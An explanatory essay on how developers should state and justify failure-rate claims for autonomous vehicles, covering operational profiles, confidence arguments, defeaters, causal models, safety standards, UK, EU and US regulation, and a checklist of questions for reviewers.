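Suppose a developer claims that a robotaxi "fails less than once in 10 million hours". The figure is a realistic target. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative limit. But the claim leaves out what counts as a failure, where the taxi drives, and whether the number is a best estimate or an upper limit. A fuller version, with invented figures, could read:

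> Until 31 October 2027, taxis running software version 4.2 will have fewer than one fatal collision per 10 million hours of driverless service on the mapped streets of Minneapolis. The developer estimated the operational profile from 2 million hours of fleet driving there between November 2024 and October 2026. For the traffic of those two years, the 95% upper confidence limit is 0.45 fatal collisions per 10 million hours. The claim allows for every scenario becoming up to twice as common. It lapses if the developer changes the software, if the operator extends the service area or hours, or if monthly counts show that any scenario category has more than doubled in frequency.

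A reviewer can check that if no scenario becomes more than twice as common, the rate can at most double, from 0.45 to 0.9, which is still below one.

By comparing the claim with the data, the reviewer can also find assumptions that the claim alone would not reveal. By the 3/n rule, 2 million hours without a certain kind of dangerous situation show only that it occurs less than about once in 670,000 hours. The claim is 15 times stricter than that, so the developer must have relied on the tail of a fitted distribution, and the reviewer knows to ask what supports that tail.

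The 95% covers sampling error only, not the possibility that the fitted distribution has the wrong form.

The conditions that void the claim must be stated in terms of quantities the operator measures. "If traffic changes significantly" is too vague to use, because two people could look at the same month of traffic data and disagree about whether the change was significant.

### The argument beneath the claim

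*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) explains a common notation for safety cases, in which explicit arguments link evidence to claims. In this notation, a claim that the developer asserts without justification is an assumption, and the operational profile easily ends up as one. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) give a template that lists the distribution of critical objects, such as pedestrians, among the assumptions about the operating environment. A developer who quotes a failure rate should turn that assumption into a claim and support it with evidence.

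The safety case assumes that the estimated distribution is adequate, meaning that its remaining errors could not push the result over the limit. To support this, the developer argues that the list of scenario categories is complete enough, that the records come from comparable places and seasons, and that the form of the fitted distribution is reasonable in the tail. For the icy-road vehicle, with its limit of 2 failures per million trips, the developer has to show that ice affects less than about 1.9% of trips, but needs only a rough estimate of the split between sun and cloud.

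The safety case assumes that the calculation is correct, including the simulator, the code and the weights. The definitions must also be consistent, so the exposure to cut-ins and the probability of failure in a cut-in must refer to the same kind of cut-in. An independent analyst can test much of this by recomputing the result from stored simulation runs.

**Operation stays within the assumptions.** *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, University of York, 2026) includes a full stage in which the developer has to show that the system recognises when it is leaving its defined operating domain and stays safe outside it. But a profile can change without any vehicle leaving the domain, for example when icy trips become more common, so the operator also needs the counts of conditions described earlier.

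Bloomfield and colleagues also use "side claims", which justify the step from the supporting claims to the main one. They note that authors often omit these from an outline for brevity, but that a real case needs them. Here the side claim is that a failure rate calculated under the assumed distribution, plus the stated margin, is an upper limit on the rate in service. Without it, the case moves directly from test results to safety, and a reader may not notice that the conclusion depends on the assumed frequencies.

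### Confidence arguments

Burton and Herd use a method, published by Richard Hawkins and others in 2011, that separates the safety argument from the reasons for trusting it. The developer marks the points in the safety argument where an assertion needs to be trusted and attaches a separate confidence argument to each. There the developer gives grounds for believing the assertion, lists the remaining doubts, and explains why they are too small to matter.

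The marked points concern context, evidence or inference. For the icy-road vehicle, a reviewer might doubt whether the documented service area matches the real one (context), whether the trip log identifies ice correctly (evidence), or whether last winter's share of icy trips is a good estimate of next winter's (inference).

Burton and Herd adopt a scale from the economist Sheila Dow to grade such doubts. The table illustrates the scale with examples for the icy-road vehicle.

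| Level | Source of doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomness in the world | The number of icy trips varies from month to month |
| 2 | Limited precision of the evidence | Ten icy trips in 1,000 give a share between 0.5% and 1.8% |
| 3 | Incomplete or unsuitable evidence | The log covers daytime trips, but the service will also run at night |
| 4 | Limited knowledge of how the environment works | "Dry" and "icy" may be the wrong division, if floods or wet leaves matter too |

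Statistics can handle levels 1 and 2. Subjective probabilities may help at level 3, but at level 4 the developer must rely mainly on qualitative judgement. Burton and Herd use the term "assurance gap" for the unknown difference between the estimated failure rate and the rate in operation, and find that this gap is particularly sensitive to levels 3 and 4. Extra simulation runs reduce only the uncertainty at level 2.

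Their example of a pedestrian detector suggests another way to deal with a level 4 doubt. Nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like, so they propose requiring the vehicle to detect all obstacles, human or not, and restricting the environment in which it drives. A similar approach sometimes works when a frequency is in doubt. For example, an operator who reliably stops the service whenever the road might freeze doesn't need to know how often it freezes.

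### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of the claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Suppose we claim, based on a trip log, that at most 1.9% of trips are icy. A record showing 4% last winter would be a rebutting defeater. Discovering that the log left out trips cancelled because of ice would be an undercutting defeater, since the claim might still be true but the log no longer supports it well.

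Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops with outside experts to find defeaters. They also suggest writing a counter-case to try to refute the claim. The developer then answers each defeater with evidence, weakens the claim, or records the doubt as unresolved.

*Defeater Cards* (2026), which uses a small drone as its example, says that teams have no systematic way to document how they find, evaluate and resolve defeaters. This makes safety cases hard to audit and gives developers room to project false confidence. A developer could, for example, fill an impressive list of twenty resolved defeaters with easy ones. A useful entry would record who raised the defeater, what evidence was considered, who closed it and what would reopen it.

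It would also give the size of the effect. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that a qualitative defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. That suits a claim such as "the log contains no duplicates" better than a claim about frequencies, where what matters is usually how far off the estimate is. If 4% of trips are icy, the vehicle fails about 4.1 times per million trips instead of 1.1, and a reviewer needs these figures to judge how serious the defeater is.

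### Causal models of the environment

A causal model shows how the assumptions depend on each other, whereas a list of defeaters treats doubts one at a time. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Burton and colleagues at York, proposes models that combine fixed constraints, probabilities and causal links. Its driving examples focus on analysing hazards and deriving safety requirements. The researchers also see the models as a basis for verifying probabilistic guarantees and monitoring the system in use.

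Causal links matter because introducing a new service can change the frequencies that its developer measured beforehand. Suppose roads are icy 2% of the time and people make half as many trips on icy roads, so about 1% of recorded trips are icy. People who dislike driving on ice may call a robotaxi instead. If demand for the taxi doubles in icy weather, about 3.9% of its trips are icy and the vehicle fails about 4 times per million trips, even though roads are icy no more often than before.

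A table that lists ice at 1% gives a reviewer no reason to suspect that ice affects demand. A diagram with an arrow from ice to demand shows the link, so the reviewer can ask whether it will be the same for a taxi. The diagram is less help with a cause that the people who drew it never thought of, because nothing on the page shows that the cause is missing.

### One number or separate arguments

Assessors disagree about whether to include model uncertainty in the final figure. Some methods assign a confidence value to each part of the argument and combine the values into one number for the top claim. Burton and Herd list versions based on Bayesian inference and on belief functions, which can leave some belief uncommitted.

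The best argument for a single number is that small doubts can dominate very small failure rates. Suppose a vehicle fails 0.5 times per 10 million hours if the assumed distribution has the right form, and 10 times if it does not. If the assessor gives the wrong form a 10% probability, the expected rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.45$$

which exceeds a limit of 1. A safety case that reported 0.5 and discussed the form of the distribution in an appendix would leave out most of the expected failures. Combining doubts also stops a developer from dismissing many small ones separately.

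Nobody measured the 10%, and an equally careful assessor might choose 5%. The expected rate would then be 0.975, and the vehicle would pass. Burton and Herd object that these methods depend on reliable confidence values, which are uncertain and subjective. A developer under pressure can also adjust the values until the expected rate is acceptable. A reviewer who sees only the expected rate of 1.45 cannot tell whether to ask for more data or a different distribution.

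Separate confidence arguments present each doubt alongside the evidence that could resolve it. But Burton and Herd acknowledge that these arguments don't quantify the risk that the overall claim is false. A regulator deciding whether to approve the vehicle therefore ends up combining the doubts informally.

In the approach of Bloomfield and colleagues, the assessor starts with a level of confidence that accounts for statistical doubt, then examines defeaters for the assumptions and derives a revised level, which can be a number or a word such as "adequate". They describe the rules for this revision as very much a research topic. Their method, Assurance 2.0, has since been used in cases about advanced AI models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that an assessor using it can also gain confidence by combining alternative arguments,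 which reduces the set of assumptions. For example, a fleet's crash record can support a scenario-based calculation because the record does not depend on the fitted distribution of cut-ins that the calculation needs.

Burton and Herd conclude that a robust case needs both quantitative evidence and qualitative argument. One practical way to combine them is to include sampling error in the quantitative estimate and report a break-even point for the remaining uncertainty. In the example above, the vehicle meets the limit as long as the probability that the assumed distribution has the wrong form is below about 5.3%. The reviewer then only has to judge whether the evidence for the distribution is good enough to put that probability below the break-even point, without agreeing on its exact value.

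### How an assumption escapes review

An assumption about frequencies can enter a safety case without anyone arguing for it, even when the original source was open about it. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, designed a way to reach automatic pass or fail decisions for a British scenario database. A regulator sets a tolerable rate $\lambda$ for outcomes of a given severity, such as fatal crashes per hour. Dividing it by the exposure $e$ of a scenario category gives the acceptable share of tests with that outcome:

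$$l = \frac{\lambda}{e}$$

If the limit is one fatal crash per 10 million hours and cars meet five cut-ins an hour, the vehicle is allowed one fatal crash per 50 million simulated cut-ins. But if cars in service meet ten an hour, a vehicle that only just passes will have two fatal crashes per 10 million hours. Further tests cannot reveal the error, because they do not measure the cut-in rate $e$.

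Myers and Saigol explicitly assume that the exposures and the probabilities of concrete scenarios are "calculated externally". The database stores them as metadata. This division of labour is sensible and better than letting each manufacturer choose its own frequencies. The risk is that the manufacturer cites the database, which cites an older study, and no one argues that the figure suits the roads in question.

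The paper, by contrast, accounts carefully for sampling error. If the acceptable rate of serious outcomes is one in 10 million, a vehicle exactly at that limit has a 37% chance of completing 10 million tests without one, so a perfect result does not demonstrate safety. The same vehicle has a 26% chance of at least two serious outcomes, so two do not demonstrate that a vehicle is unsafe. (The paper gives 18%, which is the probability of exactly two.) There is no corresponding test for an error in $e$.

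The tolerable rate also applies to each category separately. If the database manager splits cut-ins into those from the left and those from the right, each half gets the full limit and the total permitted risk from cut-ins doubles. A safety case that uses such limits needs to add them up.

The 2022 causal model of safety assurance contains a different shortcut. Burton's first formula weights each input by its probability, but the next divides the number of failures by the number of inputs measured, which treats all inputs as equally likely. Burton points this out and recommends choosing inputs that reflect the expected distribution in the ODD, so that the second formula estimates the correct failure rate.

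The formula no longer includes the distribution explicitly. The choice of tests now determines it, and a later user can easily overlook this. For the icy-road vehicle, the true rate is 1.1 failures per million trips. If half the tests are on ice, the formula gives 50 per million, and if one test in 1,000 is on ice, it gives 0.2 per million. Burton also recommends covering every class of input and testing edge cases, which makes the test frequencies differ from those the formula requires. A year later, Burton and Herd described equal probability as an assumption that may not hold and made the resulting gap a central part of their analysis.

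### What the standards require

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise from a system's limitations rather than from faults, such as when low sun blinds a camera. Developers look for the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, set acceptance criteria for each safety goal and choose validation targets to show that the system meets those criteria. Burton describes the criteria as quantitative, while Burton and Herd write only that they can be, for example as accident rates. To calculate an accident rate, developers need to know how often the triggering conditions occur.

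ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar ideas to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It treats representativeness as one of the properties that training and test data may need. Frequencies matter here too, because a data set can contain every condition in the ODD but in the wrong proportions.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but lets the developer decide how to support it. The developer must define the ODD and argue that the definition is acceptably complete. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether claims in the safety case still hold. For example, an operator could track the number of lane closures each month.

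The York guidance, by Hawkins and colleagues, has the most detailed instructions on describing the environment. It requires developers to define and validate an operational domain model, its broader term for an ODD, and to document the results. For a delivery robot in an office, listing "walls" is not enough, because some sensors cannot detect translucent walls. Developers must also validate the operating scenarios, which they can do by checking them against field data. Test cases should cover the features of the domain, combinations of features, and edge cases, which the guidance defines partly by their low probability.

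These instructions on the operating context cover which scenarios exist, not how often they occur, so a developer could follow them carefully and still have no operational profile. The definition of "sufficiently safe" also comes from outside the process, and if it is a failure rate, the developer has to add an argument about frequencies. The guidance covers work before deployment, so the operator needs a separate plan for keeping the profile up to date.

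None of the four documents supplies the frequencies. This is reasonable, since the frequencies differ between Phoenix and Minneapolis, but it means that complying with a standard is not evidence that a particular profile is right.

### The United Kingdom

The UK is still settling its safety standard for self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June, proposes that they should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Its draft principles describe behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and set no numerical targets. The department argues that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as those drivers and roads will become safer.

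That last step depends on frequencies. An examiner can watch a car give way correctly at twenty junctions, but can't see how often it will meet a layout it handles wrongly. The law partly makes up for this by requiring the Secretary of State to assess how the self-driving fleet performs every year. Behaviours do have practical advantages. An examiner can test them before a car has driven a million miles, and members of the public in the department's research tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, not statistics.

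One of the ten draft principles does address data. The National Law Review reports that comparisons with human drivers, and data derived from them, should represent comparable locations and circumstances, and British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This makes sense for a benchmark, but the same data would be a poor model of the surrounding traffic, because a self-driving car also has to cope with drunk and distracted drivers. A safety case should therefore use separate data sets for the benchmark and the traffic model.

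The consultation closed on 9 September. In October, the trade association techUK, which supports the choice of behaviours over numerical targets, reported in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department would now analyse the responses. Parliament must approve the final version, and a further consultation on the wider rules is due around the turn of the year.

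### The European Union and the United States

The EU's 2022 regulation gives only an indicative limit and leaves manufacturers to set their own acceptance criteria. European countries also helped write the UN rules of June 2026. The UK transport department had expected the version for type approval to come into force in early 2027.

The UN rules require autonomous vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to the law firm Sidley's commentary on the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rules rely on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. UN News reports that manufacturers also need audited safety management systems and that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. How well the rules work will depend largely on how closely approval authorities examine the frequencies in each safety case.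 GlobalAutoRegs lists a draft guidance document that explains the requirements for safety cases and simulation without adding obligations.

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. In July 2026, its road-safety regulator, NHTSA, announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first such standard, according to the law firm Hunton. NHTSA also gave Zoox the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi, from parts of eight vehicle standards covering features such as mirrors and windscreen wipers. Zoox still needs permission from individual states.

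A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would go further by requiring manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Smart Cities Dive reported that an earlier draft let manufacturers certify their own cases. A House subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026 (Congress Docket, 2026). If manufacturers certify their own cases, outsiders may have little chance to question an assumed distribution unless the published claim includes it.

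### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer with limited time can learn a lot about a probabilistic claim from the following questions.

| Question | An adequate answer |
|---|---|
| What counts as a failure, and in what unit is the rate? | A definition that two people would apply in the same way to the same crash report, and one unit (hours, miles or trips) throughout the calculation |
| Where do the frequencies come from? | The places, dates, hours of driving and recording triggers, with a comparison to the planned service. The name of a database is not enough |
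| Which frequencies decide the result? | A short ranked list with a break-even value for each, such as "the limit holds unless ice affects more than 1.9% of trips" |
| How much of the risk comes from situations more extreme than any on record? | A percentage, and results for at least two plausible tail shapes. If one result is above the limit and the other below, the developer needs evidence for choosing between them |
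| Which factors does the model treat as independent? | A diagram or list, with evidence for each assumption that affects dangerous combinations, or a worst case where evidence is missing |
| What does the confidence level cover? | A list of the errors it includes and those it leaves out, with a separate argument for each one left out |
| Could the real profile lie outside the range that the bound allows? | A range in terms that a traffic or weather expert can check, and the results of a search for counterexamples |
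| Do the parts of the calculation fit together? | One scenario category traced from raw recordings to its share of the risk, and a total that includes an allowance for situations that fit no category |
| Who tried to prove the claim wrong? | A dated record from people outside the design team, including doubts that remain open and any changes they caused |
| What would make the operator withdraw the claim? | Numerical thresholds, a named person with authority to stop the service, and a calculation of how long a dangerous change could go unnoticed |
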